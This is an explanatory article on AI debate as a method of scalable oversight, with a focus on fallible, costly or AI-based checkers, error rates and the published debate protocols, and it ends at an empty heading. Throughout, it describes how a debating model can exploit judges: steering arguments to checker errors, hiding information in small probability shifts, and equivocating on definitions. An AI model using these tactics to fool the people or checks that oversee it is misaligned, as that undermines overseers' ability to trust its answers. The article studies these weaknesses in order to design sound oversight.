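# AI Debate When the Checking Mechanism Is Fallible, Costly or Itself an AI

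## How debate comes to depend on a checker

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to judge directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model, picks a winner. Debate is part of *scalable oversight*, the study of how to give accurate feedback to a system that knows more, or can do more, than whoever gives the feedback. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and later versions mostly keep its rules.

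Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to go easy on the other. Debate is mostly a way to train models. A developer has a model play against copies of itself and rewards the wins, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same. Experimenters often assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie so they can count how often the lie wins.

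Debate rests on the hypothesis that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a false story against an equally skilled opponent, who only needs to find one flaw in it. If the hypothesis is right, honesty is the winning strategy, and a judge can get correct answers to questions far beyond the judge's own ability. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds is an empirical matter for each setting, and they did not claim to have shown it for human judges.

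### How a large dispute shrinks to a small one

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bob's case requires that the traveller would enjoy Bali more, can afford it, and can get there in time. Getting there in time requires, among other things, a passport. Alice disputes that part, saying the passport won't arrive before the trip. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice denies this, the whole argument about where to go depends on how long a passport office takes, which anyone can look up.

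The tree of parts and subparts is the *decomposition* of Bob's claim, and a part small enough to check directly, like the two-week wait, is a *leaf claim*. The judge can ignore the beaches and the hotel prices because Alice could have attacked those and didn't. She wants to win, so she picks the spot where Bob looks weakest, and the rules don't let her come back later for another try. If she switches to Hawaii, she loses. The judge can therefore learn something about the rest of the tree from one path through it, roughly as a novice can learn from the final score of a Go match which player is stronger.

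This assumes that Alice is good at finding weak spots. If Bob's argument has a flaw that neither debater can locate, her silence is no evidence that the argument is sound. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe it as a major obstacle for earlier debate protocols in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

Counting gives a cleaner version of the same process. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to a billion, which no judge is going to recount. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of those two figures is false too. Bob points to a half he says is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about thirty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction along the way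 and then test whether that number is prime.

Debate can greatly reduce how much has to be checked. If every claim splits into ten parts and the splitting goes six levels deep, the tree has a million leaf claims, and one debate reaches only one of them. Li and colleagues consider a less regular case, in which an AI agent has produced an entire social science study. A claim that some statistical assumption is justified might split into claims about whether particular published papers support it, and a human then judges one of those claims instead of the whole study.

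### Why the judge needs something outside the argument

So far the judge has settled every leaf claim correctly, because the examples were easy. A judge who can't look anything up goes by impressions, so training rewards debaters for sounding right, whether or not they are. Researchers call it *judge hacking* when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats it as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

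Human judges have familiar biases that can be exploited. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors. AI judges can be exploited in their own way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes *verification*, where the judge does some work of its own, such as tracing through a program, from *shortcuts*, where it treats repeating a debater's claim as checking it.

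In the 2018 paper's example, two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. A debate needs something that the debaters cannot fake. In the paper's first experiment, this was the pixels of an image, which a debater could choose but not alter. A *checker* is an attempt to get the same property for claims in general by letting the judge check a single claim with a source other than the debaters.

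The sources differ a lot in price and in what their answers are worth. The costs below are rough.

| Checker | Cost of one check | What a "yes" certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (a web search, or a lookup in a fixed text) | Almost nothing | Some document contains the statement |
| Program execution | Usually seconds of computer time | This program gave this output on this input |
| Simulator | Minutes to days of computer time | The outcome follows inside the simulated world |
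| Human expert | Minutes to hours of skilled work | A competent person looked and believes the claim |
| AI model | Cents, or less | The model answered "yes" |

None of the entries in the last column is "the claim is true", though some come closer than others. In the experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters argued about stories and quoted passages as evidence. A quotation settles a lot in that setting because the story is the final authority on what happens in it. A web page about passport waiting times can be wrong, so an accurate quotation from it settles less.

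Program execution compensates for a weakness of human judges. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Running the code settles that question, but not whether it does the right thing on untested inputs or whether the test was sensible. A simulator has a similar limit, since an engineer who simulates a bridge learns about the real bridge only as far as the model resembles it.

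Human experts check claims that no program can test, but they are slow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a long legal contract drafted by an AI, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Having lawyers read each such contract in full to produce a single training label would be far too expensive. Debate would let a developer show a rater a few sentences instead of the whole contract.

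AI models are a tempting choice of checker because they are cheap to run and will answer questions about nearly anything. The original 2018 paper already suggested training models to predict the human judge, on the grounds that there would never be enough human time. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a small experiment in which a model checked individual claims. The debaters had page-length descriptions of three invented continents and argued over 106 questions about them. The judge never saw the descriptions and could only ask another model, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whether the text supported a given assertion. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

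### Oracles, and what the proofs mean by "true"

Theorists model all of these checkers as an *oracle*. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a step-by-step computation that can ask the oracle a yes-or-no question at any step. The oracle is a black box, so the judge and the debaters can see its answers but cannot use any knowledge of how it works. The computation stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the oracle stands for human judgment together with any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) keeps that broad reading, while *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a narrower one, in which each query is a question for a human.

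Running the full computation might take many thousands of oracle questions, which is too many to ask a person. So Alice writes out the whole run, including the answers she says the oracle would give. Bob accepts it or points at one step. The judge redoes only that step, and if it was an oracle question, the judge puts it to the real oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method, with the judge inspecting only the spot that Bob has marked. In actual training, the debaters would predict a human's answers from what they have learned about human judgment, without being able to question the human raters. Only the judge's questions would take up anyone's time.

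Most of the proofs define the correct verdict as the answer the full computation would give if the oracle answered every question in it. For contracts, correctness in the 2023 paper "is defined by human judgement". That is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a clause is clear, where there may be no fact beyond what careful readers think.

Defining the true answer by what the oracle returns is a much stranger choice for the passport question. Suppose the judge consults the passport office's website, which lists a wait of two weeks, but the page is out of date and the wait is now six. The oracle returns "two weeks", so by the definition the true answer is Bali and Bob is the honest debater. A theorem guaranteeing that honesty wins holds when Bob wins, even though the traveller then misses the flight. The real waiting time doesn't appear in the mathematics, so the proof is valid whether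 or not the oracle is right. Such a theorem shows only that the verdict agrees with the oracle, and someone has to argue separately that the oracle is accurate.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what that separate argument would have to contain. They compare debate with an imaginary process, far too large to run, that explores every branch of the argument and calls a judge at every leaf. A developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, which is the part that theorems can help with. The developer must also show that the process gives mostly true answers, which requires human judgments to be accurate enough. If a model stands in for the humans, its judgments must also stay close to theirs, so the need for accurate human judgments remains. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the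 hardest parts of the case, which seems right.

Some theoretical work allows for an oracle that is wrong about the world. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the human oracle errs on at most a small fraction of questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which drops the second debater, considers robust arguments, whose conclusions stay the same when a small share of the checks are wrong.

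### Kinds of error, and the budget

A checker can call a true claim false (a *wrong rejection*) or a false claim true (a *wrong acceptance*). A wrong rejection can look ordinary. In the invented-continents experiment, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text records the payment but doesn't mention whether it was disputed, so the right answer under the rules was "not addressed". The checker answered "no". It's debatable whether that answer was strictly false, but a judge who reads it as a refutation will mark down a debater whose claim was at worst slightly too specific.

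It also matters whether the mistake repeats. A *random error* varies from one try to the next. If a checker is right 80% of the time and each try is independent, the majority of three tries is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of nine about 98%. The usual model of a noisy oracle includes this independence, and in the version that Holland and colleagues use, it holds even when the same question is repeated. A *systematic error* recurs every time. The outdated passport page will still list two weeks on the ninth visit. The Llama checker ran at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's output, so asking it again about the Directorate would most likely have produced another "no". The only way round a systematic error is to ask something different, such as by phoning the passport office or taking the argument through another branch.

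Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Systematic errors are hard to measure because the error rate depends on who chooses the questions. If a checker is wrong on one question in a thousand, a debater that learns which question it is can steer every argument to it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation similarly concentrates the mistakes in AI-written research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

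The *verification budget* is the number of checks the judge may make in one debate, or the total time or money those checks may take. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI agents that audit each other's proposals, defines it as the number of claims checked. In the experiment with the invented continents, judges had budgets of 0, 1, 2 or 5 questions, with 20 for a small subset. A simple count works when every check takes the same time and money, but it is misleading when one check is a web search and the next takes an expert an afternoon.

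In the idealized version of debate, the budget for checks hardly matters, because the debaters have already narrowed the dispute to one leaf. In a free-form debate, the judge gets a transcript with dozens of assertions, some of them true but irrelevant, and has to decide which ones to check. A noisy checker also uses up the budget faster, because checking one assertion nine times to average out the noise leaves eight fewer checks for the others. So the practical question about any such design is how much error, cost or manipulation is tolerable in its checker before the judge's verdicts stop tracking the truth.

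## Proofs about random error and the number of checks needed

Random error is the easiest kind of checker error to handle, because a judge can ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers. Proofs about debate cover it well if the number of queries doesn't matter. The central result comes from the 2023 paper in which Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the oracle model. Their simplest protocols assume an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question, so one query settles a dispute. They then let the answer vary at random, with odds that depend on the question. In the conference version, they explain that they have human raters in mind. Each query goes to a randomly chosen person, and people disagree on fuzzy questions.

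### A debate about probabilities

The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The reviewer has to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear requires human judgment, so the oracle answers that question. Alice claims that the whole procedure, if somebody carried it out, would end in "yes" with probability at least 2/3. Bob disputes this. The proof rules out close calls by assuming that the true probability is above 2/3 when the right answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no.

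The debaters go through the procedure one yes-or-no step at a time.

1. Alice states a probability for the step. For a particular study, she might say that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw.
2. The debaters toss a coin with those odds. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the step counts as "flawed".
3. Bob either lets the debate go on to the next step or stops it, which amounts to saying that Alice's 75% is wrong.
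4. If Bob stops, the judge puts this one question to the oracle many times and compares the share of "flawed" answers with 75%. If the two are close enough, Alice wins the whole debate. Otherwise Bob wins it.
5. If Bob never stops, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

The coin toss prevents Alice from picking whichever outcome suits her. Adding a number from each debater makes the toss fair as long as one debater is honest and neither sees the other's number first. To keep the numbers hidden, the debaters get them from separate copies of the models, and these copies cannot communicate.

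Suppose the right answer is no and Alice is lying. If she states a probability that is too far off, Bob stops the debate and the judge's sample supports him. If she never does, the debaters have carried out the procedure with roughly the right odds, and it ends in "yes" at most about a third of the time. Suppose instead that the right answer is yes and Alice is honest. Bob gains nothing by stopping the debate, because the sample will very probably support her, so his best option is to let the procedure run. It then ends in "yes" at least about two thirds of the time.

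The theorem is attractive mainly because the judge looks at no more than one step, however many steps the procedure has. The number of samples at that step depends only on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors.

### How small drifts add up

The rules have to allow small errors, since Alice can't know the raters' odds exactly and the judge can't measure them exactly. A liar can exploit this by erring in the same direction at every step.

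Suppose a procedure asks about each of a contract's 1,000 clauses in turn and ends in "yes" if any clause is defective. No rater would object to any of them, so the true probability of "yes" is zero. Alice, who is arguing for "yes", states a probability of 0.1% at each step instead of 0%. No single statement seems badly wrong, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 tosses comes up "defective" is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For any number of steps T, errors of about 1/T per step can add up to a large change in the final answer.

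The theorem deals with this through a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how fast an output can change when its inputs change. A computation is K-Lipschitz if altering each of the oracle's probabilities by at most δ always changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K·δ. For the search through the contract, K is about 1,000. Every computation with T steps meets the condition for some K of order T, so the condition is a meaningful restriction only when K is much smaller than T.

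Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population's yes-or-no answers, the average and whether the number of yeses is odd or even. If each person's probability of answering yes shifts by 0.1%, the average shifts by at most 0.1%, but a single changed answer is enough to switch the count between odd and even. They argue that questions this sensitive to a single answer are almost meaningless when the answers are noisy, so little is lost if a theorem excludes them.

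That is persuasive for opinion surveys but less so for contracts, where one misplaced comma can matter. If three raters check each clause and the majority decides, at least two of them have to be wrong before a sound clause counts as defective. This lowers K from 1,000 to about 35, which is still far above 1.

### Twenty million samples

The constants in the published protocol are enough to work out what the judge would have to do. The protocol sets an accuracy parameter d from K, and the other quantities follow from d.

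| Quantity | Formula | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parameter d | 150K | 150 | 1,500 |
| Gap at which Alice loses | 1/(4d) | 1/600 | 1/6,000 |
| Samples at the disputed step | 192 · d² · log 100 | 19.9 million | 1.99 billion |

With K = 1, d² is 22,500, and multiplying by 192 gives 4.32 million. The proof uses natural logarithms, so log 100 is about 4.6, and multiplying by that gives roughly 19.9 million samples. If the oracle is a person who takes ten seconds per answer, one dispute about one caffeine study would take about 28 years of full-time work. For Alice to win, the share of raters who see a flaw would have to fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

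The resulting guarantee is fairly weak. The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the entire debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability, but by a standard calculation, reaching 99% takes 231 debates, and up to 4.6 billion samples in total if Bob stops every debate.

A judge could also skip the debate and run the procedure once. That takes at most T oracle queries and gives the right answer with probability above 2/3, which is better than 3/5. With the published constants, even at K = 1, debate saves the judge queries only if the procedure makes more than about 20 million of them. This break-even point rises with K², which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim savings only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

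Most of the 20 million samples are needed only because the proof uses a loose bound for convenience. The judge has to estimate a probability to within 1/1,200, with at most a 2% chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from the true value, shows that 3.3 million samples are enough.

The value of 150 for d is also larger than necessary. When Alice lies, the proof starts from a 1/3 chance of a wrong verdict and has to stay under 2/5, which leaves 1/15 for errors. It allots only a tenth of this to drift and the rest to the chance of misleading samples. This split inflates the number of samples, which grows with the square of d but only with the logarithm of the required reliability. Setting d to 25 and tightening the other allowances to compensate reduces the judge's samples to roughly 110,000, with the same protocol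 and guarantee.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* gives a proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not memory use. Its constants differ from the printed ones, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust the formal version.

The 20 million figure is an upper limit from one particular proof and a poor forecast of what a working system would need. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to partly cancel over thousands of debates, so a developer who trains models by debate doesn't have to settle each one with 98% confidence. Human checks are also needed only in training. Once the models are in use, the protocol still runs, but nobody asks a human, and Alice's output stands unless Bob objects.

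The accuracy required of the debaters looks like a more serious obstacle. If Alice honestly says 75% and the true share is 76%, Bob can stop the debate and win. To avoid this, the honest strategy in the proof samples the oracle about 50 million times at each step of a 1,000-step procedure. Real debaters would instead have to predict raters' opinions to within a fraction of a percentage point, or to within about one point in the looser version with d = 25. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what the models can do, and they leave open whether approximate knowledge would be enough.

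The tolerance also lets a debater manipulate the judge without changing the verdict. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can shift every stated probability by a small amount Δ, less than 1/(16d), and still win about as often, while using the shifts to convey unrelated information to the judge. The total information conveyed grows in proportion to Δ²T, so with K = 1 it takes millions of steps to convey much. An extra check for persistent shifts over a window of recent steps limits this manipulation but gives the judge more work.

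### Repeating a simple check

Repetition takes far fewer checks when a claim has a definite answer and the checker just gets it wrong some of the time. If each of n independent checks is right with probability p, where p is above 1/2, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the majority is wrong or tied by exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²). For a checker that is right 70% of the time, this bound falls below 1% at n = 58. The inequality overstates the number needed here too, and an exact calculation shows that 31 checks are enough.

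The gap between 58 tries and millions comes from how precisely the judge has to measure. With the 70% checker, the judge only has to tell which side of 50% the answers fall on, and 70% is 20 percentage points away. In the caffeine debate, the judge has to estimate a probability to within 1/1,200, which is 240 times finer. The number of tries needed grows with the square of the precision, which gives the 3.3 million above (58 × 240²). For the same reason, a checker that is right 51% of the time needs about 23,000 tries.

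This suggests a design that needs far fewer checks for disputes about facts. Suppose every question in a long computation has a definite answer, and the checker gives that answer at least 70% of the time, whichever question it is. The debaters can then return to the simple protocol, in which Bob disputes a single answer, and the judge can check that answer 58 times. The honest debater wins at least 99% of the time, however long the computation is. The millions of samples are needed for questions on which raters are really divided, where the only thing to get right is how divided they are.

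Fifty-eight tries take a few minutes if each check is a short program, but still take over a week if each check needs an hour of an expert's time.

The checks also have to be independent, because repetition doesn't correct systematic errors. Suppose two checkers are both right 70% of the time. The first has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on each try. The second always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong. On a test that asks each question once, they get the same score on average. If we take the majority answer from 58 tries per question, the first is right more than 99% of the time, while the second is still right 70% of the time. On the questions the second gets wrong, it makes the same mistake 58 times, which a careless judge might take for strong evidence.

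Real checkers probably make both kinds of error. A checker that is always wrong on 5% of questions and right about 74% of the time on the others also scores 70% on a single pass. Repetition can raise its accuracy towards 95%, but no higher. A single accuracy figure can't separate the two kinds of error, so a developer who wants to know what repetition can achieve has to ask each test question many times.

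Polling more people has the same limit. If most raters share a misconception about what counts as a methodological flaw, a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong answer. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing the question as well as asking several people, and rephrasing is more likely to avoid the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their theorem as only a partial answer to flawed human judgment. They leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some set of questions, whether that set is random or the worst possible one of a limited size. In their conference slides, they list as future work the danger that debaters will seek out questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

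### Counting the bits a judge reads

Even a judge whose checks are always correct has to find the right thing to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge can inspect, across the input and the debaters' messages, and still be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. The messages can be as long as the debaters like.

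Suppose the answer is the output of a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts what she wrote or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, which takes log₂(s) bits for a circuit of s gates, and then reads what Alice wrote for that gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit of a million gates, Alice writes a million bits and the judge reads about 23.

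The same idea works for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate, which might take the judge a long time to evaluate. Alice then writes out the judge's evaluation step by step, and Bob points to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an input of n bits, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n. They also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits, and that choosing at random where to look lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

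The paper illustrates this with a million-bit input, for which it says around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is. That is a little optimistic, because 20 is just log₂ of a million and leaves out the factor that multiplies the logarithm. If evaluating the debate takes a circuit with n² gates, the formula gives 43 bits. The difference hardly matters in practice, since a person can read 43 bits about as easily as 20.

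More importantly, these are bits of text, not calls to a tool. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 are only the address of the place the judge should look. The judge then checks whether a gate has combined two bits correctly, which takes no outside help. Suppose instead that Bob's address leads to the claim that a study has a clear flaw. The judge can still read the claim quickly, but the count doesn't include the work of finding out whether it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effort of consulting humans about their values as an open problem. So the theorem shows that debate can lead a judge to the disputed spot with little reading, but the verification budget begins to matter once the judge gets there.

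The theorem also assumes that the judge evaluates that one gate correctly. If the judge gets it wrong, the verdict is wrong, and the other 999,999 gates can't correct it.

### Resting everything on one experiment

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) similarly reduces the number of scientific measurements needed. A learner must choose the more accurate of two AI models, with help from two rival debaters, one of whom is honest. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, as AlphaFold does. Testing one prediction often means synthesising and purifying the proteins, then imaging them with an electron microscope.

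A learner working alone needs roughly 10,000 such experiments to estimate the models' error rates to within one percentage point. With two debaters, the learner can draw the same sample of proteins and ask each debater what the experiments would show. The learner accepts their reports as long as they match. At the first protein where they differ, the learner runs the one real experiment it needs, sees which debater was right, and uses only that debater's reports from then on.

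Canetti and colleagues also handle a harder case, in which both models are so accurate that an ordinary sample might contain no errors. Their protocol can still find a model whose error rate exceeds the better one's by at most a small fraction of that rate, and the learner still needs to look up the truth only once. However, the debaters may need computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

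The proof of the one-experiment method requires an oracle that always gives the same answer, and it treats that answer as the truth. But real experiments can fail. Suppose the two models disagree about 1,000 proteins, and model X is right on 600 of them while model Y is right on 400. The honest debater reports this accurately. The liar reports the opposite result for every protein, which makes Y look better by 600 to 400. The learner tests the first protein, but the sample is contaminated and the result matches the liar's report. The learner then adopts the liar's reports for all 1,000 proteins and picks Y.

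A learner who ran all 1,000 experiments would be much less likely to choose wrongly, even with equally bad equipment. If each experiment independently gives the wrong result 5% of the time, X would lead by about 590 to 410. The errors reduce the margin a little but don't change the choice. With one experiment, the chance of a wrong choice is 5%, and the learner couldn't tell from the result that it had happened.

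Random failures of this sort are easy to guard against. Running the decisive experiment three times and taking the majority result cuts the risk from 5% to about 0.7%, still with far fewer than 1,000 experiments. Repetition doesn't help if something about that particular protein makes the microscope give a wrong result every time. A liar who knew about such a protein could report truthfully until it came up, win the dispute over it, and lie freely afterwards.

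Canetti and colleagues mention a safeguard that would help with this, although they propose it for the case where neither debater is reliably honest. At the end, the learner lets the losing debater point to a false report by the winner and runs a second experiment to check it. In the example, the honest debater could choose any of the other 999 proteins. If the second experiment went against the liar, the learner would know that either both debaters had filed false reports or one of the experiments had failed, and could run more experiments before choosing a model.

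## Proofs and arguments about errors that debaters can find

Repeating a check doesn't correct the checker's systematic errors, and a debater who knows where those errors are can steer the argument towards them. A simple condition for when honesty is the better strategy determines how much systematic error a debate can withstand.

### When honesty earns more than lying

Suppose a debate comes down to one leaf claim, which the checker settles. If Alice is honest, she loses only when the checker wrongly rejects a true leaf. Call the probability of that *a*. If she lies, she wins only when the checker wrongly accepts a false leaf, which happens with probability *b*. With one point for a win and none for a loss, honesty earns 1 − a on average and lying earns b. So honesty pays better when 1 − a > b, which is the same as

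a + b < 1.

The difference, 1 − a − b, is the margin in favour of honesty. Scoring a loss as −1 instead of 0 doubles the margin but doesn't change its sign.

When a + b is exactly 1, an honest Alice and a lying Alice win equally often, so the verdict gives no evidence of whether Alice was honest. This is true of a coin toss (a = b = 0.5) and of a checker that accepts everything (a = 0, b = 1). When a + b is above 1, a lying Alice wins more often than an honest one, so training on the verdicts teaches the model to lie.

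This condition looks easy to meet. A checker that wrongly rejects 60% of true claims still meets it if it wrongly accepts fewer than 40% of false ones. Only the sum of the two error rates matters, although one kind of error is often much more common than the other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, wrong acceptances made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings.

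The same threshold appears in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong with no opponent. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that wrong answers die out when the margin is positive and take over when it is negative. At zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. They then trained a small Qwen model to write Python while corrupting its rewards at random, and its accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicts. While the margin stays positive, shrinking it mostly slows learning rather than changing the final result.

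Rad and colleagues set the error rates themselves, and the model could not raise them. In a debate, the error rates a and b depend on which leaf reaches the checker, and the debaters can influence that.

### What a search does to a good checker

The numbers below are hypothetical. The checker always gets the same 2% of questions wrong, and its errors on different leaves are independent.

| How the leaf reaches the checker | a | b | Margin |
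|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| The opponent searches 100 true leaves for one that the checker rejects | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| The liar can also choose among 100 places to put the false leaf | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.73 |

The chance that the checker is right about all 100 leaves is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.13, so a search finds at least one mistake 87% of the time. If only the opponent can search, honesty is still Alice's better strategy, but she loses most of her debates even when she is honest. If the liar can search too, lying wins 87% of the time and honesty 13%. The checker would still score 98% on any test that draws its questions at random.

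When both debaters can search for errors, lying becomes advantageous once the tree has 35 leaf claims. To prevent this in a tree with a million leaf claims, the error rate would have to be below about 7 in 10 million, which no human expert or AI model is likely to achieve.

The example is pessimistic in assuming that the debaters can recognise every mistake the checker would make. If they could recognise only one in ten, a search of 100 leaves would succeed 18% of the time and the margin would be 0.64. The margin therefore depends on how many of the checker's errors the debaters can find. Training tends to increase that number, because the debaters see how the checker ruled in thousands of earlier debates.

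Real mistakes also tend to cluster by subject. If all of a checker's errors concern tax law, they don't affect most honest arguments, so a stays well below 0.87. Clustering does much less to lower b, because a liar who can bring tax law into the argument will do so.

### Writing the argument and picking the leaf

The example gives the debaters two powers, which most protocols divide between them. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims and Bob picks which one to dispute, as in the query-counting protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Li and colleagues let Bob either choose the sub-claim to debate next or show that Alice's decomposition is too sensitive to small errors.

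Letting a debater pick which leaf is checked mainly raises *a*. A dishonest Bob facing an honest Alice can search her true leaves for one that the checker will reject, and a longer argument gives him more chances. But he can only pick from the leaves Alice wrote, and she can write them to avoid the checker's weaknesses. In the example, 13% of trees with 100 leaves contain no leaf that the checker gets wrong. If Alice can choose among ten unrelated decompositions, she has a 76% chance of finding at least one such tree, which lowers *a* from 0.87 to 0.24.

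The power to write mainly raises b. If Alice is lying, she has to put a falsehood somewhere, and she looks for a place where the checker will accept it, so an honest Bob can point to the false leaf and still lose.

Alice's power to write the claims seems more dangerous than Bob's power to choose among them, because Bob's list is finite and she has nearly endless ways to phrase and divide a claim in ordinary language. A protocol can restrict her when the subject allows it. In the debate about counting primes, the rules fix where each range splits, so she controls only the numbers she gives. Nobody has a comparable rule for dividing a claim about a social science study.

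Alice may not need the checker to make a mistake. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could define the same term differently in different sub-claims. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe for heavy vehicles. In one leaf, she states that the bridge has carried heavy vehicles for years, where "heavy" means over 3.5 tonnes. In another, she states that a 40-tonne truck is a heavy vehicle. A checker who sees either leaf alone, with its definition, will correctly accept it, but it doesn't follow that the bridge can carry the truck. Prover-estimator debate, on which Buhl and colleagues base their safety case, doesn't penalise a debater for such inconsistencies, unlike protocols with cross-examination.

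### Letting Bob overrule some of the answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, proposed a defence against systematic human errors. The usual proofs assume that the full computation gives safe answers even when people are systematically wrong about some questions, which Irving considers a strong assumption. He instead assumes that the computation would be safe if people made no systematic errors, and that they make such errors on at most a fraction ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. He leaves errors in known places to other remedies.

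In this version, Alice argues for a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate depends on a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice now argues for Bali, and people wrongly believe that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Bob knows that it takes six, so he marks that question and corrects the answer. Alice's argument then fails unless she can support the same conclusion another way, for instance by pointing out that the traveller has a second passport that is still valid.

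The same argument works in general. If people err on at most an ε-fraction of questions, Bob can mark exactly the questions they get wrong and fill in the true answers. No false claim survives that, so a claim that survives everything Bob could do must be true. With debaters of unlimited ability, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

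But Bob can also overrule people when they are right. If there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob can change ten answers. If Alice's case is a single chain of reasoning, he can break it by changing one answer it depends on. To be sure of winning, she needs at least eleven separate lines of support, each sufficient by itself.

The rule reduces b in the earlier condition to zero because no lie wins against best play, so the judge can trust Alice's wins. But for a true claim that has no robust argument, a rises to 1. The sum of a and b is then 1, so the judge can't tell from Alice's defeat whether her claim was true.

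### A snapshot called Cliff

Bob can't write down his set, because a list of every question he would overrule is far too long. He also can't be allowed to choose the questions as he goes, because then he would mark whatever Alice relied on, and nobody could tell whether he was staying within his share.

Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate, once the question is known. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the human oracle, Cliff decides whether to reject it. Cliff returns to the saved state after each decision, so earlier moves in the debate can't influence later rejections. Alice and Bob both know how Cliff will respond and can plan around it. To enforce the limit on rejections, the protocol gives Cliff a random sample of questions and checks that he doesn't reject too large a share. This takes no human time because nobody has to answer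 the sampled questions.

Cliff has to work out a lot in advance, including which questions the debate might reach and where people are likely to be wrong about them. Irving suggests that it may be possible to build Cliff's decisions gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he doesn't know how, because different branches can raise overlapping questions.

The equilibrium also assumes debaters of unlimited ability. Real debaters can mark only the errors they can recognise. If an honest Bob doesn't realise that people are wrong about the passport wait, he has no reason to mark the question, and the lie gets through.

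### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters ask

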